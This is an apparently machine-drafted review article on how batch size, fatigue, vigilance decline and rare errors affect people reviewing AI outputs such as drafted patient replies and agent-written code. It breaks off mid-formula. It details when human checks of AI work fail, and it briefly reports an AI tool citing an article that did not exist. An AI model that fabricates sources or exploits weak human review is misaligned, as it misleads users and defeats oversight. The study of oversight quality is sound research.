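# Batch size and cognitive load in human review of AI outputs

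## What a review batch is and how missed errors are measured

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before, or soon after, it takes effect. The output may be a change to a program, a label on a picture, a draft clinical note, or a request from an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) for permission to run a command. The reviewer gives a verdict on each item, usually to approve or reject it, before moving to the next. A batch is the run of items a reviewer works through without a break.

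Primary care physicians in the United States do this kind of work when a language model drafts their replies to patients' messages. The physician reads the message and the draft, then sends, edits or discards the draft. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues simulated such a queue. Twenty physicians each handled 18 messages with AI drafts, and 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. This result sets only an upper limit on the detection rate. The group had 80 chances to catch a planted error (20 physicians, 4 errors each). If 19 physicians missed at least one, the group caught at most 61 of the 80, or 76%, and may have caught far fewer.

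Eighteen messages is also a short queue. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites earlier work finding that physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds each. The simulation cannot show whether a physician checks the 150th message as carefully as the 18th.

### Five quantities

"Workload" can mean at least five things. Batch size is the number of items in a batch. Item size is how much material one item contains. Time per item is how long the reviewer spends on each item. Time on task is how long the reviewer has worked, or how many items they have reviewed, since their last break. Total daily volume is the number of items across all the day's batches.

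Suppose a physician checks 120 drafts a day in four batches of 30, spending one minute on each 80-word draft. The table describes the tenth draft in a batch, then shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Arrangement | Batch size | Item size | Time per item | Time on task | Daily volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 80 words | 60 seconds | 10th draft | 120 |
| Two long batches instead of four | **60** | 80 words | 60 seconds | 10th draft | 120 |
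| Longer drafts, read faster | 30 | **160 words** | 60 seconds | 10th draft | 120 |
| Quicker verdicts | 30 | 80 words | **30 seconds** | 10th draft | 120 |
| A later draft in the same batch | 30 | 80 words | 60 seconds | **28th draft** | 120 |
| A fifth batch | 30 | 80 words | 60 seconds | 10th draft | **150** |

The table separates these quantities by counting time on task in items. If it were counted in minutes, it would depend on pace, because a reviewer reaches the tenth draft after nine minutes at the slower pace and after four and a half at the quicker one. Time on task is still linked to batch size, since only a long batch has a 45th item. If reviewers did worse on the tenth draft of 60 than on the tenth of 30, tiredness from the batch could not be the cause, because they would have done the same work up to that point. They might be pacing themselves for the longer batch.

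Changes in real workplaces are rarely so clean. In a comment piece, *Like drinking from a firehose*, information-management academics Tate and Yang describe how a colleague with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which a specialist then needs hours to check. In that case, item size and time per item rise together. Daily volume can also grow without anyone needing the extra items. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that the software at a large New York health system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered.

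Experiments can vary item size while keeping the number of items fixed. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 participants each judged 15 AI answers that ran from 42 to 150 words. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead multiplies the number of outputs per period by the reviewer time each requires. The product is useful for staffing but doesn't indicate what share of errors reviewers will catch. For example, 120 drafts at one minute each and 60 drafts at two minutes each both take two hours, but reviewers may not catch the same share of errors in both cases.

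### Three forms of batch

Reviewers can judge items one at a time or together, and one case from software development includes both. Bashi AI, a London startup, has AI agents write much of its code, which reaches the product through pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague must approve). *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the firm's technical lead, describes a redesign that agents had built as a chain of eight pull requests. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, each with its own written review. This is the sequential form, in which the reviewer gives a verdict on each item in turn. An agent then folded the upper seven pull requests into the lowest, and the engineer approved the result, 1,325 changed lines across 56 files, with one decision. The material was largely the same as in the eight separate reviews. Manji points out that the records cannot show whether the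 engineer examined the combined change as closely as the separate approvals implied the parts had been examined.

Some users approve future items with a single decision. Agents that work on a person's files often ask permission before each action, but users can switch on a mode that allows everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 80 of the 290 reports it analyses to users who had done this. Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

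In the remaining form, the reviewer watches several streams at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several AI coding sessions side by side. Eight of them usually ran three sessions. Each developer's maximum ranged from three to eight, except for one who sent small isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. No queue puts the items in order, so the developer has to notice when a session has finished, stalled or asked a question, and these developers sometimes didn't. A count of missed errors in this setting has to include the items the reviewer never opened.

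The three forms place different demands on working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention and working memory. A physician who checks a drafted reply must keep the patient's question, the current medication and the proposed dose in mind together. A developer who moves between three sessions must also reconstruct what each session was doing every time they return to it. Long and colleagues studied this burden through context switching, monitoring effort and the recovery of lost context.

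Cognitive load depends on more than the number of items in a batch. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that re-approving a pull request whose content had not changed took almost no effort. Ten such approvals may take less effort than reviewing one unfamiliar change.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

An item is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either flags or approves it. The hit rate (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, and the remaining faulty items are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items the reviewer flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty, and it matters when comparing studies because rarity can itself change how people detect errors. Prevalence was 22% in the physicians' queue and 47% in the experiment on answer length, where 7 of the 15 answers had planted errors.

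Prevalence also depends on what counts as one item. If 2% of code changes are faulty and faults occur independently, a bundle of eight changes contains at least one fault about 15% of the time. A reviewer of bundles therefore faces a higher prevalence than a reviewer of single changes, even though the faults are the same.

Signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a signal from background noise, combines the two rates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. A miss can then occur because the cue is not on the screen, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) had earlier applied the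 theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs.

In the simplest version of the theory, every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault: a dose that looks high, a test that seems to check nothing. Sound items give some too, by chance. Plotted by amount of evidence, the sound items form one bell curve and the faulty items another of the same width, further along, and the two overlap. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer begins to flag. Both follow from the two rates:

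d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty items from sound ones. The value c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a perception study that uses both formulas, a positive c indicates a leaning towards "no", which in review means a leaning towards approval.

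In small samples, z can be infinite. This happens, for example, when a physician catches all four planted errors, for a hit rate of 100%. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, another perception study, handles such cases by adding 0.5 to the affected cell count.

### An invented day with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 AI outputs in a day, half in the morning and half late in the afternoon. Each half contains 10 faulty outputs and 490 sound ones. The reviewer catches 8 of the faults in the morning and 6 in the afternoon. The table shows two different afternoon scenarios that could account for this drop.

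| | Morning | Late: criterion moved | Late: discriminability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Sound items flagged, of 490 | 49 | 15 | 120 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.94 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Items approved, of 500 | 443 | 479 | 374 |

For the morning, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Their difference, d′, is 2.12, and minus half their sum, c, is 0.22. On the first afternoon the z values are 0.25 and −1.87, so d′ is still 2.12 but c has risen to 0.81. The reviewer distinguishes faulty items from sound ones as well as before but wants more evidence before flagging anything. As a result, the reviewer misses two more faults and sends back 34 fewer sound items for needless rework.

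On the second afternoon, false alarms rise as hits fall. The two curves have moved closer together, lowering d′ to 0.94, and the reviewer is confusing good work with bad. Telling the reviewer to flag more readily could reverse the change on the first afternoon, but on the second it would recover some faults only by adding to the 120 false alarms. Psychologists call a fall in hits with time on task the vigilance decrement. It can come from either a greater reluctance to flag or a weaker ability to tell good work from bad, and the hit rate alone does not distinguish the two.

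The example treats its rates as exact, but real daily counts vary by chance. A reviewer whose true hit rate stayed at 80% would still catch six or fewer of ten faults about one time in eight. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop from 49 false alarms to 15. When faults are rare, a change in the reviewer's criterion will usually show up in false alarms long before there are enough missed faults to detect it.

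A higher criterion is sometimes the right choice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how the best criterion depends on prevalence and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. With 980 sound items and 20 faulty ones, a neutral criterion (c = 0) is best only if a missed fault does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed fault does less harm than that, the best criterion is above zero, which favours approval.

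In AI oversight, a reviewer's criterion can shift without any loss of detection, though in the clearest recent case the reviewers were AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the level of detail in that account varied. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed. The models could always see the evidence that exposed each error, which helps explain the near-perfect detection. These results don't establish how people would respond.

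*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* calculated d′ and the criterion separately for volunteers who compared pairs of faces under three conditions, which differed in the identity information the volunteers received beforehand. The confidence intervals for d′ overlapped across all three conditions, so the study gave no clear sign that this information changed how well people told faces apart.

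### Why a high approval rate proves little

A perfect reviewer of the 1,000 outputs would approve 980, or 98%. A reviewer who flagged 20 outputs at random would also approve 98%, but would catch an average of 0.4 of the 20 faults. In the invented day, the approval rate is lowest, at 75%, where the reviewing is worst, because most of the flags are wrong. An approval rate depends on prevalence, discriminability and criterion together, so nobody can work out all three from the approval rate alone.

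Low acceptance is just as ambiguous. Staff at the New York health system used 19.4% of the AI drafts, but a clinician may skip a draft because the message needs no answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed changes before sending, so an edit doesn't necessarily mean that the clinician caught an error.

The records at Bashi AI have the same weakness. Reviewers asked for changes on 18 of 344 pull requests, about 5%, over the last weeks of the study, and Manji concludes only that some reviews included objections. An approval can even hide an error that the reviewer caught. One engineer found a problem in two pull requests and approved both on condition that someone fix it. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix.

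Calculating a hit rate requires a count of all the faults in the reviewed items, including those the reviewer missed. One way to get this count is to review a sample of approved items again, more slowly, although the second reviewer can miss faults too. The other is to plant known faults, called seeded errors, among the real items, as Biro and colleagues did with their physicians. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks for both kinds of evidence before a firm may claim that human approval is a working control, along with approval times and rates of editing and rejection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the detection rate for seeded errors alongside approvals per hour and time spent on each item. Speed and rejection figures are easy to collect and can raise a suspicion of careless approval, but they don't give a hit rate. To calculate d′ and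 the criterion, an organisation must also record how often its reviewers flag items that are sound.

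## How detection changes as a review session goes on

The invented reviewer caught 8 of 10 faults in the morning and 6 of 10 late in the afternoon. Psychologists have studied declines like this since the 1940s, first with radar operators and simple laboratory displays, and later with medical images. None of the experiments below used AI outputs, so their results can apply to AI review only by analogy.

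### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). According to a wartime report, detection dropped after about 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

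Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face one step each second and occasionally jumped two steps. Observers had to report each double jump. Shalev gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in 30, so between 0.7% and 1% of the movements were double jumps.

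In 1948, Mackworth published results from watches that lasted up to two hours. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end of the watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the alertness of tank crews. Mackworth advised limiting watches that need constant vigilance to 30 minutes.

Some of his observers worked under other conditions. Those who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group expected a telephone call while they watched the clock. They were urged to try harder in a single call after an hour, and their detection rose sharply. Telling a third group to be especially alert while a model aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone made no difference.

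Later experiments found an earlier decline. On many tasks, detection fell for the first 20 to 35 minutes of the watch and then stopped falling, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. A 30-minute limit therefore doesn't prevent most of the decline within a watch. Its value depends on how well the break restores the observer for the next watch.

### What makes the decline larger

Mackworth counted only detections, so his results can't separate a loss of discriminability from a higher criterion. See and colleagues addressed this in a 1995 meta-analysis, which pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. All reported a measure of how well people told signals from other events. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reports that discriminability fell in the large majority of these conditions, with a mean effect size of 0.73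 and a median of 0.55. See and colleagues calculated each effect by dividing the drop between the first and last periods of the watch by the unexplained variation in scores. An effect of 0.73 therefore means that the drop was large relative to that variation, but it doesn't show how many signals people missed.

Two features had stood out in earlier research. One was the event rate, which is the number of events, signals or not, that an observer must check per minute. The other was whether observers had to compare each event with something in memory.

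A 1979 experiment by Parasuraman shows how event rate and memory load combine. In one task, listeners heard bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone, so they could judge each burst on its own. In the other, they heard a series of tones and reported any that were slightly louder, so they had to remember the normal loudness. The events came at either 15 or 30 a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations, but sensitivity (d′) declined only when listeners had to remember the normal loudness and the tones came at 30 a minute.

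See and colleagues found that the effect of pace depended on the type of signal and whether the task relied on memory. For sensory signals such as brightness or loudness, a faster pace increased the loss when the task relied on memory, from almost nothing at the slowest pace to an effect of about 1.0 at the fastest. For letters, digits and other symbols, a faster pace increased the loss to about 0.5 when everything needed was visible, but slightly reduced it when people had to compare the symbols with something in memory.

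Code and prose consist of symbols, and their reviewers often compare them with something remembered, such as a specification. The meta-analysis therefore does not straightforwardly imply that a faster pace will make these reviewers' decline steeper. Its predictions also covered 5 to 60 events a minute, whereas a physician who spends 36 seconds on each patient message handles fewer than two messages a minute. A single message can contain several things to check, though. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about radiology, where one image may have several regions that are hard to classify, so the reader may experience a high event rate.

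### Three explanations and their predictions

Researchers disagree about why detection falls. The table compares three explanations in their simplest forms.

| Explanation | Effect of a break | d′ during the session | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention becomes depleted | Rest restores detection | Falls, especially in demanding tasks | Rise, if the criterion stays the same |
| The observer gets bored and the mind wanders | A change or interruption helps, even without rest | Stays the same while the observer attends, but lapses lower the measured value | Fall |
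| The criterion rises | Helps only if it also lowers the criterion | Stays the same | Fall |

The depletion account holds that continuous work uses up attention, a limited resource. *Is Semantic Vigilance impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?* (2018) describes this resource as renewable, so rest should help. The effect of Mackworth's half-hour break fits this prediction. Grier et al. (2003) cite further evidence from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. People report a high workload on vigilance tasks, although the tasks look easy and dull. This counts against the older view that observers fail because they have too little to do.

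Mackworth's telephone message is harder to explain by depletion, because it improved detection without giving anyone a rest. So is the result of a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Depletion could still explain both results if the message made observers draw on spare capacity and 30 seconds is enough to recover, but a theory that allows both explanations predicts little about how long a break should be. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which chosen and imposed breaks reduced the decline, but note that not every study found this.

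Boredom and mind-wandering explain the telephone result more easily, since an interruption brings the observer's attention back to the task. Some experiments with complex displays also support this account. Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, perhaps because the work was more engaging. But Jerison found a steeper decline when people watched three displays instead of one, and Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a low level. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the conflict unresolved. The high workload scores don't rule out boredom, because keeping attention on a dull task may take effort.

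Lapses of attention are also hard to recognise in the data. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, starts approving a quarter of the items without reading them. The hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 7.5%. As a result, d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.69 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.59. The reviewer appears to have become less discerning and more reluctant to flag, even though they judge the items they do read exactly as before.

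On the criterion account, observers come to expect fewer signals and so demand more evidence before reporting one. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that people tend to report too many signals at first, then fewer, until the number they report roughly matches the true number. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969, the share of events that were signals ranged from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while d′ did not change. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

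These findings conflict with See and colleagues' conclusion that a true loss of discriminability is widespread. *The vigilance decrement* argues that no single explanation will cover every case and that several causes can act together. The remedy depends on the cause. Rest should help a depleted reviewer, while feedback on missed faults might be enough for one whose criterion has risen.

### How much discriminability is really lost

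In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many reported losses of discriminability were really changes in the criterion. Modern vigilance tasks are often short and easy, so people make almost no false alarms even at the start. When their criterion rises, hits fall, but false alarms are already too rare to fall much further. The calculated d′ then drops, although people can still tell signals from other events as well as before.

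They tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects, while for another, some named creatures without four legs, which were much easier to report by mistake. When the researchers analyzed all the responses, both groups seemed to lose discriminability. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the creatures without four legs, the loss disappeared and the change in criterion remained.

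Other results support the same conclusion. A 2021 study by Luna and colleagues found the loss of sensitivity only in people whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero. In the same year, simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles showed that A′, an alternative to d′, falls when the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true discriminability stays constant. With a standard correction for extreme rates, d′ largely avoided this problem. Skinner, Cook and colleagues studied one continuous task and stated their conclusion in the title of their May 2026 conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

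Fraulini and colleagues replied to Thomson and colleagues in 2017 that their argument had theoretical and methodological faults, and *The vigilance decrement* adds that it ignored much of the older literature. In some of those older experiments, d′ fell even though there were plenty of false alarms. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani measured how often people responded to signals of different strengths early and late in a session. They found a loss of discriminability, a higher criterion and more lapses. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied this method to Luna's data, the apparent loss of discriminability turned out to be lapses.

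Observers did miss signals, but these disputes cast doubt on the 0.73 as a measure of lost discriminability. Some of the 0.73 may come from changes in criterion or from lapses, and nobody has repeated See and colleagues' classification with methods that separate the three.

### Six radiology experiments

Radiology is closer to document review than Mackworth's clock is. Its readers are trained professionals, each image contains a lot of material, and an abnormality stays visible while they look for it. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues reanalysed six experiments, combining two of them into one dataset. Each analysis included 8 to 22 readers, who judged 27 to 100 cases in a session. The table shows how performance changed from the start to the end of a session. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

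| Images | Cases per session | Hit rate (percentage points) | False-alarm rate (percentage points) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | −3 | −9%* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | −5 | not recorded |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | −27* | −18%* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | −7 | −23%* |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | −8* | −16%* |

The hit rate fell significantly only for the chest CT scans and chest X-rays. For bone X-rays, readers caught about the same share of fractures throughout but raised fewer false alarms. In the shortest mammogram sessions, they improved on both measures.

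The decline was by far the largest for CT scans. Readers gave the lowest possible score, meaning no sign of a nodule, to 10% of the abnormal scans among the first 25 cases and 41% among the last 25. The scans scrolled at a fixed speed, which gave readers less control over their pace, and each contained 20 sections, more images than a case in the other experiments. Either feature could have contributed to the decline.

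Session length could also explain the results, since hits fell significantly only in the 100-case sessions. But all the sessions of 50 cases or fewer used mammograms, and none of the longer ones did, so the comparison can't separate session length from image type. The bone X-ray results are also harder to interpret because readers saw 30 easier cases before 30 harder ones, though the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

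In the 50-case mammogram sessions, eye-tracking cameras recorded where readers looked. By the end of a session, readers spent an average of 0.6 seconds less on each location, but they took no longer to first look at an abnormality. It is unclear whether the shorter looks did any harm, because the change in hit rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, and readers knew they were taking part in research. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues chose the experiments because they had access to the raw data, but the experiments were not designed to measure change over a session. They also ran many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The results show that trained readers' performance can change considerably within 100 cases, but they don't establish a safe batch size.

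### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many choices in a row wears people down, so they increasingly choose whatever is easiest or most usual. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which concerns what people detect.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges defaulted to refusing parole.

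Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and those without a lawyer usually came last. They also succeed less often, so the order alone could lower the rate of favourable rulings towards the end of a session. Glöckner (2016) suggested that because favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to end the session with refusals. His simulations showed that this could account for much of the drop.

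The data don't record which rulings were right, so even with a fair ordering of cases they could show a change in the judges' decisions but not in their accuracy. The approval rate in a review queue can also change when no one is tired, for instance if reviewers leave difficult items until last.

Decision fatigue also drew support from ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited store of willpower. A 2016 replication by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect close to zero. This weakens the case for decision fatigue but not the depletion account of vigilance, which concerns the resources used for attention and working memory rather than willpower.

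### What carries over to documents and code

Mackworth's pointer moved every second, so observers could not set their own pace. A person reviewing code or a clinical note usually decides when to move on, and can slow down for a difficult passage or pause between items. These pauses may help, because laboratory observers do worse when events come at irregular times, which prevents them from resting between events. Control over pace also allows people to speed up, as the radiologists did in every study that recorded their times.

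Faults in documents also stay visible. A wrong dose remains on the screen until the physician sends or discards the draft, whereas a double jump is over in a second. People miss brief signals more often than lasting ones, although in simple tasks the benefit of extra time levels off at about four seconds. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. A developer who watches several AI coding sessions at once is in a position more like the radar operator's, because something important can happen in one session while the developer is looking at another.

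Many reviewers can choose when to stop, which observers in laboratory studies can rarely do. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that this choice may be one reason breast-screening specialists in England showed no drop in cancer detection over as many as 200 cases. Reviewers who must clear a queue before a deadline have less of this freedom, even without a fixed shift.

Real consequences may also help, because professionals have more reason to care about a missed cancer than volunteers have to care about a missed clock jump. But consequences are not enough on their own. The wartime radar operators were trained and motivated, and they still missed submarines that went on to attack Allied ships. They also had to watch for brief signals at a pace they didn't control.

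## Why rare errors are missed when most items are correct

A rested reviewer can still miss faults simply because they are rare. In the six radiology experiments, at least 41% of the cases were abnormal, but only about 0.3% of routine mammograms show cancer. People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a knife in an X-rayed bag or a T among Ls, so it applies to code and prose only by analogy.

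### From bags to mammograms

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their observers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% of the bags did.

Wolfe later reported a similar gap among radiologists at a Boston hospital. They missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% when they read 100 cases in one sitting and half the cases showed cancer (WBUR, 2011). Wolfe warned that the 30% doesn't measure the hospital's performance, because the set included many difficult cases. The higher prevalence may have prevented more misses than the long batch caused, but the radiologists may also have read more carefully in a study session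 than in the clinic. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of displays and one with targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ did not change reliably. This matches the first of the two invented afternoons, when only the criterion moved. The 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

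The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback, which mostly confirms that nothing was there, strengthens the expectation that nothing will be there next time. In one road-hazard experiment, the effect appeared only with feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right. But radiologists seldom learn this right away, and those in Boston still missed more cancers in the clinic.

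### Attempts to remove the effect

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes to the search task that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. These included having two people search together, forcing slower responses and adding more common targets. The only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also raised false alarms.

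Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by scattering known targets through the task. Their paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, lists several failures in the intervening years. In some experiments, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly. Filming people improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. Studies disagree about whether having two people search the same displays helps.

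*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that people were no longer more likely to miss targets when targets were rare if they picked out whatever most resembled a target in every display, whether or not one was present. Becker and colleagues point out that people using this strategy select something even when no target is present. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the selected object was a target, the low-prevalence effect returned. Asking a code reviewer to name the most suspicious line in every change might have the same limitation. It could direct attention to the right line, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether to reject the change.

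### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the extra misses with what psychologists call the multiple-decision model. It treats a search as a series of small decisions followed by a decision to stop:

1. The searcher inspects one location, such as an object in a bag or a line in a code change.
2. They compare the evidence of a fault there with their criterion. If there is enough evidence, they flag the item and the search ends.
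3. If there isn't, they either continue to another location or stop, depending on whether they have reached their quitting threshold. This is the amount of searching after which they decide that nothing is wrong.

When faults are rare, reviewers need more evidence before they call something a fault (a higher criterion) and stop searching sooner (a lower quitting threshold). They can therefore miss a fault by looking at it and dismissing it, or by stopping before they reach it. Wolfe and Van Wert found that the criterion and the time people took to declare a display empty both changed with prevalence, while d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, and the time taken to find a target did not. Eye-tracking studies also show that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for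 Threats*.

Small changes in both thresholds can together lower the hit rate considerably. A reviewer who looks at the faulty line in 95% of faulty code changes, and recognises the fault in 95% of those cases, has a hit rate of 90%. If faults become rarer and the two figures fall to 80% and 88%, the hit rate drops to 70%. A reviewer who stops early also inspects fewer sound lines that might look wrong, so false alarms can fall as well. An organisation that records only verdicts could mistake early stopping for a stricter criterion, because telling them apart requires knowing which lines the reviewer opened.

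Attention can also drift during the search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Once the researchers accounted for these reports, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target. They still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because the statistical models were often close. The timing results support this, since people were quicker to declare a display empty when targets were rare, and mind-wandering alone doesn't explain that because people took longer when their minds wandered.

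### When the work comes from a machine

The prevalence effect occurs even when no machine has offered an answer. Reviewers of AI outputs also face automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and complacency, a decline in monitoring after a machine has proved reliable.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. The users said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. One said: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some reduced their checking on purpose, while others realised only later that they had done so, one of them after finding a citation to an article that did not exist. Several described approving actions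 or asking for repairs without following what the AI was doing, so frequent interaction is poor evidence of careful review.

The same researchers then ran a controlled study in which 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that the automatic checks detected, and in the remaining two it had a fault that they missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

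Participants left the undetected fault in place in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61%. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault, including the repair, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some participants saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it, so people failed to notice anything in fewer than 61% of tasks.

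The agent's first version was faulty in four of the six tasks, so rarity can't explain this result. A more likely reason is that the code looked finished and had passed its checks. The study therefore can't show how much worse people would do if only one task in 200 were faulty.

The effect of a warning seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 undetected faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that one correct item is enough to make a reviewer less careful.

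In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on reliance over a longer period. People who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or acceptance rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### When checking less makes sense

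Checking a machine less as it improves may be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who wants to minimize the total minutes lost to checking, repairs and missed faults.

Suppose a share q of AI drafts is faulty. If a draft has a fault, the worker finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find a fault. Each extra minute of checking is therefore less productive than the one before. A fault takes R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and costs c minutes later if they don't. The expected cost is:

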